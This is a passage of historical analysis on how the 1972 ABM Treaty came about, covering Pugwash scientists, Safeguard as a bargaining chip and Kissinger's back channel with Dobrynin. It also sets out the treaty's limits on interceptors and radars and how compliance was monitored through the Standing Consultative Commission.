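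Parity helps explain the timing. By the time SALT opened, the Soviet Union had almost as many ICBMs as the United States, so a freeze no longer meant accepting a smaller missile force. Moscow could discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, as Kosygin had demanded. But parity explains Moscow's willingness to limit missiles better than its willingness to limit interceptors. To explain the limits on interceptors, Adler and others point to conversations between scientists.

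### What the scientists contributed

Soviet and American scientists had been meeting since 1957 at the Pugwash Conferences, private gatherings on nuclear weapons. At the January 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann gave a paper on missile defence and the arms race. The physicist Frank von Hippel writes in *Arms control physics* (Physics Today, 1989) that in 1964 American scientists proposed a treaty to limit ABM systems. He credits two Soviet scientists with helping to persuade their government: Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

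Adler argues that the ideas behind the treaty came from an American "epistemic community", a network of experts whose knowledge gives them influence over policy. These experts worked out the theory of arms control, the American government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and the theory then spread to the Soviet Union. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista puts more weight on the Soviet scientists who brought the argument back to the Soviet Union. His 1999 book *Unarmed Forces* is the main source for this account, and its publisher describes it as the first to examine what such activists achieved on the Soviet side.

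In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani checks each step of Evangelista's account. There is good evidence that Americans changed some Soviet scientists' minds. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, and two Americans who knew him credited the informal meetings he had attended in between. Soviet scientists could also reach the leadership. In 1967 a leading scientist and a military official disagreed about ABM limits at a conference, which caught Soviet leaders' attention, and that December Soviet officials sat in on a smaller Soviet-American study group.

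The last step, from hearing the argument to acting on it, is much harder to establish. Very little evidence survives of what anyone told Brezhnev about arms control. Soviet officials did use the American argument in public and in negotiations, but they may only have been telling the Americans what they wanted to hear. Rani considers two possibilities about equally likely. Either Soviet technical advisers had all given up on missile defence, in which case the leaders would have accepted limits anyway, or some still believed in it, in which case the scientists' warnings were probably crucial.

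Soviet engineers seem to have kept some hope for missile defence, since they began work on a successor to the A-35 in 1971. Kosygin could already repeat the scientists' argument in February 1967, but it did not persuade him then. Between that conversation and the spring of 1970, the Soviet Union nearly matched the United States in ICBMs and cut back the A-35, while the United States began building its own defence. These changes explain the timing better than the meetings do. The scientists' influence more plausibly explains why Soviet leaders, once they had other reasons to bargain, were ready to treat defences as dangerous and to propose such strict limits on them.

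In Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, the former chairman of the Federation of American Scientists recalls a letter in which a group of Soviet scientists said that American physicists had changed the views of senior Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s. Both the letter's writers and its recipients had a stake in believing that such contacts worked, but their account agrees with the other evidence that Soviet physicists changed their minds.

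### Sentinel and the protests against it

Johnson had been under pressure to build an ABM system. In 1966 Congress voted money to deploy Nike-X, but McNamara declined to spend it. NZPA-Reuter's *Missile Cut Wanted* reported in January 1967 that the administration would ask Congress to moderate its demands during talks with Moscow. At Glassboro Johnson told Kosygin that he had held back full ABM development to give negotiations a chance. Kosygin gave him no date for negotiations, and in September McNamara announced a light ABM system, Sentinel, with fifteen sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii.

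America's allies worried about how Moscow would react to Sentinel. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the British Foreign Office had publicly warned of "dangerous repercussions", and that people in London thought Brezhnev and the Soviet military might now press for more weapons against Kosygin's wishes. The Soviet Union kept building missiles, as it had before Sentinel, but within a year it also agreed to talks.

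Opposition at home did more damage to the programme. The Army chose sites in the suburbs of large cities, which would make the system easier to expand later, as McNamara had feared. Residents did not want nuclear-armed interceptors nearby or low-altitude nuclear explosions overhead. Between 1,000 and 2,000 of them attended a meeting outside Boston during a blizzard. Members of Congress received many letters and threatened to freeze the programme's funding.

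According to Adler's notes, Herman Kahn, a supporter of missile defence, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who usually spoke in public on defence opposed the ABM system. When these scientists testified to Congress, they separated technical questions from political ones, which made it harder for the Pentagon to rely on the simple claim that more weapons meant more safety.

### Safeguard and the Senate

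Nixon had accused the Democrats of delaying missile defence during his 1968 campaign, but soon after taking office he paused Sentinel for a review. On 14 March 1969 he replaced it with Safeguard, which used the same interceptors and radars but moved them away from cities and was meant first to protect Minuteman silos. The administration now accepted that even a heavy defence of cities might leave 30 to 40 million Americans dead, and that silos were easier to defend.

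Safeguard was to have twelve sites, some of them protecting missile fields. The system as a whole would also guard against an accidental launch or a small Chinese attack, so it kept some of Sentinel's purpose. The first two sites were near Grand Forks in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana, where few voters lived nearby to object.

The change of location did not win over the Senate, where members worried about the arms race, the defence industry's influence and the system's technical weaknesses. In August 1969 senators split evenly over Safeguard, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew cast the vote that saved it. If one more senator had opposed the programme, Nixon might have gone to Helsinki with no ABM system under construction.

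In January 1970 Nixon announced that he would go ahead with the second phase of the ABM system, and in February his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, requested a third site, in Missouri. In April the House Armed Services Committee approved funding for that site and for early work at others, including Washington. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee reduced funding for four of the extra sites.

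### Keeping a weapon in order to trade it

Some senators who doubted Safeguard could still vote for it as a bargaining chip, something a government keeps partly because its rival will make concessions to have it removed. If the United States expected little protection from its interceptors but the Soviet Union feared they would become a national defence, the United States could give them up in return for a limit on Soviet missiles, which it valued more. If Congress cancelled the interceptors first, Moscow would get what it wanted without accepting that limit.

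Safeguard was useful as a bargaining chip only as long as Soviet leaders expected the programme to continue. They would have an incentive to wait if they thought Congress would soon end it, and no reason to make concessions if they thought the Americans were only pretending to want it. Supporters of the bargaining-chip argument were therefore asking senators to fund the system convincingly enough to secure a deal, so that the United States would not have to build it.

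Burr finds that Nixon and Kissinger saw Safeguard as a way to get concessions on Soviet offensive missiles. They also wanted some defence for its own sake. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban on ABM systems was "probably not in our interest", because it would help the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike. He questioned whether a president would stand as firm in a crisis if he expected heavier retaliation. Crisis stability was supposed to produce this kind of caution, which Kissinger saw as a drawback. Trading Safeguard became more attractive as Congress made the full system unattainable.

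This fits the broader argument of James Cameron's *The Double Game* (2017), a history based on declassified conversations between Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon and their closest advisers. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) summarises it as an account of presidents who struggled to reconcile their personal convictions about the arms race with their public positions. *The Rise and Fall of the ABM Treaty* (2018), CSIS's announcement of a panel on the book, also stresses the complicated motives and reservations of the presidents behind the treaty. Kissinger privately advised against an ABM ban in 1969, but in June 1972 he told members of Congress that the treaty would remove a dangerous competition and reduce the incentive to build more offensive weapons. The public case for mutual vulnerability is therefore poor evidence of what its advocates believed.

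The timing gives some support to the claim that American missile defence worked as a bargaining chip. Kosygin would not set a date for talks while Johnson held back from deployment, and the Soviet government agreed to talks only after the United States announced Sentinel. But the Soviet missile force was growing throughout this period, so the timing alone cannot separate the effect of American interceptors from that of approaching parity. Rush called Safeguard a "catalyst" for the agreements, but he was a Pentagon official defending an expensive programme after a visit to the North Dakota site.

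The April 1970 proposals show how awkward the tactic was in practice. The Americans offered to limit each side to the defence of its capital, although they were building at missile fields and had not yet asked Congress for a full Washington site. Burr calls the origins of the offer murky, but thinks Nixon and Kissinger may have expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped the administration ask for more Safeguard money. When the Soviet delegation responded with interest, Laird and a member of Kissinger's staff worried that a leak would weaken support in Congress, since senators would have little reason to pay for twelve sites if Moscow was ready to accept one each.

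Each government was preparing to limit a weapon that it doubted it could build well or fund. Soviet leaders had a system that could stop only a small attack, and Nixon had one that had survived the Senate by a single vote. The bargain is therefore less surprising than if either had believed a reliable national defence was within reach. It was still a concession, because a treaty would bind both countries even if the technology later improved. But Kissinger's advice in 1969 suggests that the Nixon administration would have tried to keep its system if it had worked and Congress had supported it.

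## Negotiating the treaty during the Vietnam War, 1969–1972

Both governments now had reasons to limit ABM systems, but they took two and a half years to agree on how. The hardest question was whether to limit only defences or offensive missiles as well. Throughout the talks, the United States was at war in Vietnam and the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam.

### A late start

The invasion of Czechoslovakia had ended Johnson's plan for talks in August 1968. Nixon took office the following January and was in no hurry to revive it. Garrity and Mahan write in *Nixon and Arms Control* that he and Kissinger saw SALT as one part of détente, a policy of easing tension with Moscow, rather than an end in itself. Nixon and Kissinger hoped that a series of agreements would give Soviet leaders too much to lose by stirring up conflicts elsewhere.

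Nixon and Kissinger also practised linkage, making agreement on one issue depend on Soviet conduct on others. Under this policy they saw value in withholding even a date for the talks. In May 1969 Thompson, acting on instructions, told Dobrynin he hoped they could soon discuss a date and place. Kissinger then pointed out to Nixon that the president had not yet decided how to proceed, according to a State Department record.

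By the time the talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, the United States had successfully tested MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* describes this as the only significant harm caused by the delay in starting the talks, because the negotiators then put no limits on MIRVs.

### Capitals, missile fields or no defences

The delegations met alternately in Helsinki and Vienna, for several months at a time. They could not agree on which weapons counted as strategic. The Soviet Union wanted to include American nuclear weapons based in Western Europe, and the United States wanted to leave them out.

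In August 1970 the Americans proposed that each side keep at most 1,900 missile launchers and heavy bombers, including no more than 1,710 missiles. The United States had 1,710 missiles at the time, while the Soviet Union was still building more. Burr describes the talks as stagnant from that autumn until the following spring.

The two sides also bargained over which places each could defend:

| Date | Proposed by | American sites | Soviet sites |
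|---|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | United States | Washington | Moscow |
| August 1970 | United States | Washington, or none | Moscow, or none |
| March 1971 | United States | Four missile fields | Moscow |
| July 1971 | United States | Washington, or three missile fields | Moscow, or three missile fields |
| August 1971 | United States | Washington, or two missile fields | Moscow, or two missile fields |
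| September 1971 | Soviet Union | Washington and one missile field | Moscow and one missile field |
| Early April 1972 | Soviet Union | Washington and one missile field | Moscow and two missile fields |
| 22 April 1972 | Accepted by both | Washington and one missile field | Moscow and one missile field |

The Soviet Union accepted the first American offer, and the United States then spent more than a year trying to replace it. Nixon worried that senators who supported Safeguard would turn against SALT if an agreement stopped work at the missile fields. In March 1971 he told Rogers, his secretary of state, to offer a plan with four American sites "for the sake of bringing our SALT position in line with our budget requests". He knew his negotiators thought Moscow would never accept the plan, but he hoped it would make the Soviets fear that Safeguard would grow into a national defence.

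Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator and head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, presented the plan on 26 March. The Soviet delegation thought it absurd and asked why the Americans would not stick with the capitals.

The military case for the missile fields was also weak. In January 1971 two members of Kissinger's staff told him that, against the worst Soviet threat they could foresee for 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about 10 more Minuteman missiles than no defence. In 1966 McNamara had estimated that a light defence would save around 200. In August 1971 Kissinger admitted to Harold Brown, a member of the delegation, that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He was keeping them because the administration had asked Congress to fund them and because he thought they put pressure on Moscow.

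Smith and Brown preferred a complete ban on ABM systems. A ban would have been easier to verify than a limit, and would have left neither side with working sites to expand. But in 1971 Nixon forbade the delegation to raise the idea again. Kissinger told Smith that he had detected no Soviet interest in it, and Moscow would have had to tear down a system it had nearly finished.

### Whether to limit defences alone

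In December 1970 the Soviet Union formally proposed agreeing on ABM systems first and limiting offensive weapons later. Some American officials agreed, because they expected the missile race to slow once neither side had a national defence to get through.

Nixon and Kissinger did not want an agreement on defences alone, because it would have given up their bargaining chip, the Safeguard missile defence system, without limiting Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union was adding some 200 ICBMs a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*, and the United States was adding none.

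Kissinger took the dispute to Dobrynin through a private channel of meetings and telephone calls that he and Nixon hid from the State Department, the Pentagon and Smith. On 9 January 1971, at the Soviet embassy, he offered to accept an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union would start no new ICBM launchers while the two sides negotiated a fuller limit on offensive weapons. Dobrynin confirmed in February that the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, agreed in principle. He then spent much of the next two months in Moscow, where the leadership was busy with a party congress.

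By late April the Soviet government had accepted the outline. The two governments published it on 20 May in a joint statement, which Nixon read on television (Nixon 1971, *Remarks Announcing an Agreement on Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*). They said they would concentrate that year on an ABM agreement and, "together with concluding" it, would agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons.

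The United States gave up its demand for a single agreement on offensive and defensive weapons and accepted a separate, permanent one on defences. In return, the Soviet Union accepted that the ABM agreement had to come with some limit on offensive missiles. The two governments had not yet decided how many ABM sites to allow or which offensive weapons to include.

They did not fully agree on the timing either. Kissinger asked Dobrynin to put the word "simultaneously" into the private letter from Kosygin that accompanied the statement. Dobrynin said the letter already implied it and going back to the Politburo would cause delay, so Kissinger settled for writing down his own understanding. Within days the Soviet delegation in Vienna said it would discuss the missile freeze only after the two sides finished negotiating the ABM agreement. Kissinger complained to Dobrynin and told the American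 ambassador Kenneth Rush to slow down separate talks on the status of Berlin, on which Moscow wanted a settlement.

### The private channel and Smith's delegation

While Kissinger waited for an answer to his offer, the Soviet delegation made a very similar proposal to Smith. On 4 May, at a dinner in Vienna, Semenov suggested pairing an ABM agreement with a limit on ICBMs, and the following Sunday he spent five hours on a boat explaining the idea to Smith. Smith did not know that Kissinger had already proposed it, and reported it to Washington as a new Soviet position.

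Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on 11 May to protest. According to a transcript reproduced in a State Department note, he said that Nixon would take the episode as "a personal affront". Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to make an offer, and told Kissinger, "We are not children. We know who is boss." Kissinger could not tell his own government that it had misunderstood the Soviet position, because it did not know he had been talking to Dobrynin.

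Kissinger finally told Smith about the channel over breakfast on 19 May, the day before the announcement. In Smith's record, published by the State Department, he says he cared about the result rather than the process and thought the result was good, but found the drafting imprecise. He also warned that the statement weakened the American bargaining position by assuming there would be an ABM agreement. Rogers learned of the channel the same day and was clearly upset.

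The secrecy also led Kissinger into a serious mistake about submarines that nobody else was in a position to catch. On 28 January 1971 he accepted, more or less casually, Dobrynin's suggestion that the freeze exclude submarine missiles, at a time when the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year. When Smith's delegation later argued for including these missiles, the Soviet negotiators answered that the deal with Kissinger still stood. Kissinger writes in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that he helped design the instructions Nixon gave him and that the president was not interested in the technical details of SALT.

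Kissinger spent part of early 1972 trying to bring submarines back into the arms agreement. He succeeded by offering the Soviet Union a limit of 62 modern submarines, which Burr says was the fleet Moscow had wanted in the first place. The White House then had to browbeat Rogers and Smith into accepting the offer.

Kissinger told Smith that only a highly secretive process could have produced the May understanding. Kissinger and Dobrynin did take only four months to break a deadlock that had lasted more than a year. Semenov's offer suggests that the official delegations might have reached the same understanding, although he may have been able to make the offer only because the Politburo had already accepted Kissinger's terms in private.

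The delegations settled which ABM sites each side could have. In April 1972 they went skiing together in Lapland. On the flight back, Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, told two Soviet officials that in his personal view each side might defend its capital and one missile field. Eight days later, in Moscow, Brezhnev read the idea out to Kissinger as a response to an American proposal. Kissinger jokingly called Garthoff "an adviser to your delegation" but accepted the idea.

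A month later Nixon and Kissinger went to the Moscow summit without the delegation, because they did not want to share the credit. They summoned the delegation only on 26 May, the day of the signing, and typists were still redoing parts of the treaty after the delegates arrived. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the official documents describes the messages between Smith and Kissinger as often "a dialogue of miscommunication, if not outright misunderstanding".

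### The freeze on missiles

Nixon and Brezhnev also signed the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers for five years while the two sides negotiated a fuller treaty. In the text that the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces, each country promised not to start building ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, and not to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The main figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*:

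| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

Under the protocol published by FAS, a country could exceed its starting number of submarine launchers only by retiring an equal number of older launchers. The totals therefore stayed at 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, a Soviet lead of 38 per cent. In August 1970 the United States had proposed a total of 1,710 for each country.

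*Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from May 1972, defended the unequal numbers. The United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers and could not have a new type of missile submarine before 1978 or 1979. Without the agreement, the gap might have grown, though the notes conceded that the Soviet Union may not have intended to build more. The United States also kept its lead in bombers and warheads, because the agreement limited neither.

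The talks produced no limit on warheads because the Nixon administration did not want to give up MIRVs. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that a MIRV ban would leave the United States with fewer warheads to fire back after a Soviet first strike. When Smith learned of the May 1971 understanding, he asked Kissinger whether it was clear that the halt would not cover Minuteman III, the new missile with three warheads, and Kissinger said it was. Smith replied that this would restrict Soviet programmes and not American ones, and implied that it would be "quite a trick if we could pull it off".

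The ABM Treaty removed most of the original reason for MIRVs, which was to get through Soviet defences. By 1972, however, the United States was also using them to make up for having fewer missiles. A freeze on launchers still let both countries put more warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union, with larger missiles, would eventually have room for more warheads.

### Did the treaty depend on détente?

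The United States was fighting a Soviet ally when it negotiated the treaty, and the war was getting worse when Nixon signed it. North Vietnam launched a major offensive on 30 March 1972. Kissinger raised the war with Brezhnev on his secret trip to Moscow in April and made little progress. On 8 May Nixon announced that American forces were mining Haiphong harbour, through which much of the Soviet aid to North Vietnam arrived. The Soviet leaders still went ahead with the summit. Nixon arrived in Moscow two weeks later and signed the treaty on 26 May.

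Linkage had not worked as Nixon intended, at least over Vietnam, and Burr writes that it "fell short". Nixon had hoped that progress on SALT would make North Vietnam worry about what Moscow might be conceding, but he signed without getting the help he wanted. If either government had made good behaviour elsewhere a condition, there would probably have been no treaty in 1972.

But Brezhnev had much more than the treaty to lose by cancelling the summit. The Soviet Union wanted to expand trade and settle Europe's borders and security, and it had already reached an agreement on Berlin with the United States, Britain and France in September 1971. Nixon had visited Beijing in February 1972. Kissinger had long expected the Soviet leaders' fear of an American partnership with China to make them easier to deal with, and had told Nixon in 1971 that "we can whipsaw the two of them."

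At the summit the two governments also signed an agreement to prevent incidents between their navies and a set of Basic Principles for their relations. In the text of the Principles circulated by the United Nations, they disclaimed any special rights in world affairs and promised joint commissions wherever feasible. The Soviet government had spent the 1960s catching up with the United States, and it valued public recognition as an equal for its own sake.

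The Soviet leaders may have gone ahead after Haiphong because they wanted the arms agreements enough to ignore the war, or because they wanted to protect everything else they were getting from détente. The order of events favours the first explanation in the case of the ABM Treaty, because Moscow endorsed the capitals-only plan in August 1970, before the Berlin agreement and the American opening to China. The missile freeze is harder to explain this way, because the Soviet Union had resisted it and accepted it only while Kissinger was using Berlin and China as leverage.

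Détente also gave both sides a deadline, the May 1972 summit. Nixon wanted agreements to show voters in an election year, and after months of argument over radar limits, negotiators settled them just before the summit. The invasion of Czechoslovakia had stopped the talks in 1968, when the two sides had not yet exchanged proposals and Johnson had only a few months left in office. By 1972 they had a nearly complete treaty, and cancelling would have hurt both leaders far more than in 1968.

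The condition that the United States attached to the treaty concerned offensive weapons, not Vietnam. On 9 May, the day after Nixon announced the mining, Smith formally warned the Soviet delegation that the United States might withdraw if the two countries did not agree on more complete limits on these weapons within five years.

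## What the treaty banned and how compliance was checked

Smith's warning did not delay ratification. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty on 3 August 1972 by 88 votes to 2, Lang reports. The two opponents, James Buckley of New York and James Allen of Alabama, thought it immoral to give up an available means of defending the population, an objection close to Brennan's. The treaty took effect on 3 October.

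The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* has sixteen articles, and the heads of the two delegations also initialled seven agreed statements on how to interpret them. These were the main limits:

| Article | What each country promised |
|---|---|
| I | Not to defend its whole territory against long-range missiles, and not to provide a base for such a defence |
| III | To deploy ABM systems at no more than two sites, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each |
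| V | Not to develop, test or deploy ABM systems that are sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile on land, or launchers that fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly |
| VI | Not to give other missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter long-range missiles, and to put new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward |
| IX | Not to transfer ABM systems to other states or deploy them abroad |

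Articles V, VI and IX mostly blocked ways around the limit of 100 interceptors. The limit counted only those at launch sites, so a launcher that reloaded quickly could have fired many more from a nearby store. An interceptor with several separately guided warheads would also have got around the limit, and one of the agreed statements banned it. Another agreed statement extended the ban on transfers to cover blueprints.

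### What 100 interceptors could do

Each site had to fit within a radius of 150 kilometres. The centres of the capital site and the missile-field site had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, so that the two could not merge into a regional defence. The Soviet Union could keep its system around Moscow. The United States could finish its site at Grand Forks but had to tear down what it had started to build at Malmstrom.

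In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1974), which cut the allowance to one site each. Both gave up little by this, because neither country had started on its second site when they signed the treaty, and Congress had not funded one around Washington. The protocol allowed each government to move its site once between its capital and a missile field, with advance notice, in a year when the treaty was due for review. The Grand Forks site has been inactive since 1976.

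One hundred interceptors can destroy at most 100 warheads. The Interim Agreement left the Soviet Union with about 1,618 ICBM launchers. If each missile carried one warhead and no interceptor missed, the American site could stop about 6 per cent of the warheads. Including the 740 Soviet submarine launchers lowers the share to about 4 per cent.

Moscow's defence would also have stopped only a small share of a US missile attack. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, projected that new triple-warhead missiles would raise the Minuteman force to about 2,100 warheads. Even if each of the 100 permitted interceptors destroyed a warhead, they would stop less than 5 per cent of that force. Putting several warheads on each missile (MIRVs) therefore made the permitted defences even weaker.

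The interceptors would matter more after a first strike. If only 200 of a country's missiles survived, as in the example of countries A and B, 100 interceptors could in principle stop half of them. But all the interceptors would be at one site, and the retaliating country could aim at cities beyond their reach. It could also launch missiles from its submarines. The treaty therefore protected each country's ability to retaliate, as long as that country kept a reasonably large force.

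The treaty kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other, but smaller nuclear powers did not have that reassurance, because neither superpower had to remain vulnerable to them. Kissinger's office expected critics to complain that the Moscow system would give the Soviet Union some protection against China, Britain and France. If they worked, a hundred interceptors could have stopped much of an attack by a country with only a few dozen missiles.

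### Why radars mattered most

The treaty could hold interceptors to a low number, but a government might still prepare for breakout, which means leaving or breaking an agreement and quickly building what it banned. The government could mass-produce interceptors and launchers fairly quickly, but the large radars that find warheads and guide interceptors took years to build and were easy to see from space. *Soviet SALT Cheating*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, calls these radars "the long leadtime component" of any ABM system.

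A country planning a breakout would therefore want its radars in place first. If it had none beyond its permitted site, it would have to start by building them, the slowest and most visible part of the work, and its rival would have years to respond by adding warheads or submarines.

This is why Article I prohibited a "base" for a national defence as well as the defence itself. In a letter sent to Nixon with the treaty (State Department, 1972), Rogers explained that the word covered radars built for another purpose if they could support a nationwide system, so a government could break the treaty without deploying more interceptors.

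In deciding which radars to count, the negotiators were most concerned about phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically instead of turning an antenna. Rogers called electronic steering especially useful for missile defence. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) measure a radar's potential by multiplying its average power in watts by the area of its antenna in square metres. A radar that emits an average of 100,000 watts through a 30-square-metre antenna has a potential of three million, the figure that the two sides assigned to the smaller of the two big radars at Grand Forks. They agreed not to deploy phased-array radars with a higher potential except at ABM sites and test ranges, or for early warning, tracking objects in space or checking compliance with treaties.

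At the capital site, a country could put ABM radars only inside six circles, each no more than three kilometres across. At a missile field, it could have up to two large radars and eighteen smaller ones.

Early-warning radars were the most difficult exception. Both countries wanted them, since a government that knows what is happening is less likely to fire by mistake. But these radars are large and can also track warheads, and as early as 1970 the American delegation had complained that the Soviet Hen House early-warning radars had "a significant ABM potential". The negotiators therefore required new ones to be on a country's border and face outward, where they could see missiles coming but would be little help in defending the interior. This rule was later at issue when the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia.

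The other exceptions depended on what a radar was for, which was harder to check than its size or position. In October 1978 the Soviet Union complained about two American radars under construction in Massachusetts and California. It feared that, together with other radars, they could support a national missile defence. The United States replied that they were replacing obsolete radars and were for early warning, though they would also track objects in space, and it supplied technical details.

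Engineers were also learning to build radars faster. A State Department report printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) described a Soviet system, then under development, with one type of radar that crews could put up in months. It estimated that a complete site would take about half a year to build, but a nationwide defence would still take years. The warning time that the treaty relied on could therefore shrink as the technology improved, even if neither side broke a rule.

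### Checking from a distance

Article XII left each country to check the other with its "national technical means", meaning satellites and other sensors it could use without entering the other's territory. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspection. Sidney Graybeal, who had been the American commissioner responsible for discussing compliance, told the Senate committee in 1979 that Soviet leaders treated secrecy as a national asset. In 1964 they rejected an American proposal to freeze missile numbers. The reason they gave was that it would have required extensive inspections, but Graybeal thought another main reason was probably that they were behind.

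American planners found a way around this problem in about 1966, when they began to focus on limiting launchers instead of missiles, because launchers were easier to monitor from a distance. Graybeal said that improvements in American monitoring had made the SALT agreements possible.

Each country also promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede it. Rogers gave the example that neither side could disrupt a satellite in orbit. The governments did not have to change their existing construction practices, so a roof that had always covered a building site could stay.

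In 1975 the United States suspected that the Soviet Union had broken its promise not to interfere, and looked into reports that it was blinding American satellites, perhaps with lasers. The State Department report says analysts traced the events to large fires along broken gas pipelines in the Soviet Union.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

A satellite can show that a radar exists, but not always how its owner intends to use it. Article XIII therefore set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise such questions. It met at least twice a year, usually in Geneva, and each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and experts. The commission had no judge, could not impose penalties, and could settle a question only if both governments agreed.

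The Standing Consultative Commission kept its proceedings private. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told senators that this made the discussions unusually candid. Graybeal, his predecessor, said it allowed the two sides to clear up an ambiguous event before outsiders declared it a violation. The secrecy also made it hard for the public to judge how well the commission worked, although several congressional committees received reports of what it agreed.

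Graybeal listed eight complaints from the United States and five from the Soviet Union, covering both the ABM Treaty and the missile freeze. The Soviet Union objected, for example, to shelters of about 2,700 square feet that American crews put over Minuteman silos while they worked in bad weather. The Americans insisted that the shelters were legal, but reduced their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979. When the Soviet side questioned how the Malmstrom site had been dismantled, the Americans showed photographs from before and after.

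Graybeal listed the American complaints that mattered to national security and put one about Article VI, the ban on turning air defences into missile defences, at the top. If the Soviet Union could upgrade air defences such as the Tallinn system, it might acquire a national missile defence without exceeding the limit of 100 ABM interceptors.

In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw signs that a radar from the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft missile system had tracked long-range missiles as they came down towards an ABM test range. The Soviet military might have been upgrading the SA-5 or gathering data for a new system, but it might also have been using a good radar to measure the flight of its own test missiles. According to the State Department report, the SA-5 would have needed much more testing, and visible changes to other parts of the system, before it could intercept missiles.

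Article VI banned testing such a radar "in an ABM mode", but the treaty did not define the phrase. Seven weeks before the signing, Smith's delegation had given its own definition, which covered a radar that took measurements of a descending target missile, but the Soviet delegation had not adopted it.

The United States raised the matter early in 1975, at a special session of the commission. The Soviet side replied that it had not tested any air-defence radar in an ABM mode, and that the treaty did not restrict the use of other radars for safety and measurement at test ranges. Soon afterwards, the Americans saw that the tracking had stopped.

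The Soviet Union never admitted a violation, and the Americans could not tell whether it had abandoned an upgrade or had collected all the data it wanted. The Standing Consultative Commission then worked out a definition that both sides accepted, which *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* dates to 1 November 1978. The commission's *Agreed Statement* barred both countries from using air-defence radars at test ranges to measure long-range missiles, and from testing air-defence and ABM equipment at the same time on the same range. It also named each country's two ABM test ranges, after a new Soviet radar on the Kamchatka peninsula had raised the question of where they were.

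Americans disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was complying. *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a 1978 press article, reports that Melvin Laird, Nixon's former defence secretary, had accused the Soviet Union in *Reader's Digest* of cheating. Cyrus Vance, then secretary of state, told the Senate that it had exploited loopholes but committed no clear-cut violations. The Heritage Foundation later claimed that the Soviet Union had repeatedly tested air-defence missiles against targets at ABM altitudes, but the 1979 State Department report said American monitoring had found no tests of such missiles against long-range missiles.

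Graybeal argued that cheating would harm a government's weapons programme even if it went undetected, because hiding tests would delay the programme and make the weapon less reliable. He did not claim that the United States would catch every violation. His argument was especially strong for missile defence, which had to work the first time against an attack that nobody could rehearse in full.

### What the treaty left open

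The treaty did not ban research, which satellites could not have monitored inside laboratories. Article V covered developing, testing and deploying the prohibited kinds of ABM system. Both countries could also develop and test fixed, land-based systems at their ranges, with up to 15 launchers. Kissinger's office planned to use this allowance to develop a better defence for missile silos. It expected engineers to finish the work within the five years of the missile freeze, and wrote that the United States could leave the treaty and deploy the system if Soviet missiles became too threatening.

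New technology was harder to cover, because a laser, for example, could destroy warheads without an interceptor or a launcher. Article II defined an ABM system by its purpose, countering long-range missiles in flight, and listed interceptors, launchers and radars only as what such systems "currently" contained. Agreed Statement D added that if either side created ABM systems "based on other physical principles", limits on them would be "subject to discussion" and agreement.

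Rogers told Nixon that neither country could deploy an ABM system based on other physical principles, such as lasers, unless they amended the treaty. Agreed Statement D did not mention developing or testing one, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration and its critics disagreed about whether the treaty allowed that.

The treaty also applied only to defences against "strategic" missiles, but did not define the speed or range at which a missile became strategic. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* notes that it drew no precise line between ABM systems and the defences against shorter-range missiles that it left unrestricted. This mattered little until engineers, who had mostly been struggling to stop any missile at all, could build a mobile system for shorter-range missiles that might also hit some long-range ones.

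The treaty was loosely tied to limits on offensive weapons. Article XI committed the two countries only to "continue active negotiations" on them. Smith had set a five-year deadline for a fuller agreement, but in a unilateral statement that the Soviet Union had not accepted as a condition, and the deadline passed without one being reached. At the first review of the treaty, in autumn 1977, both governments nevertheless concluded that it was working and did not need amending. They signed SALT II, a treaty limiting offensive weapons, in June 1979.

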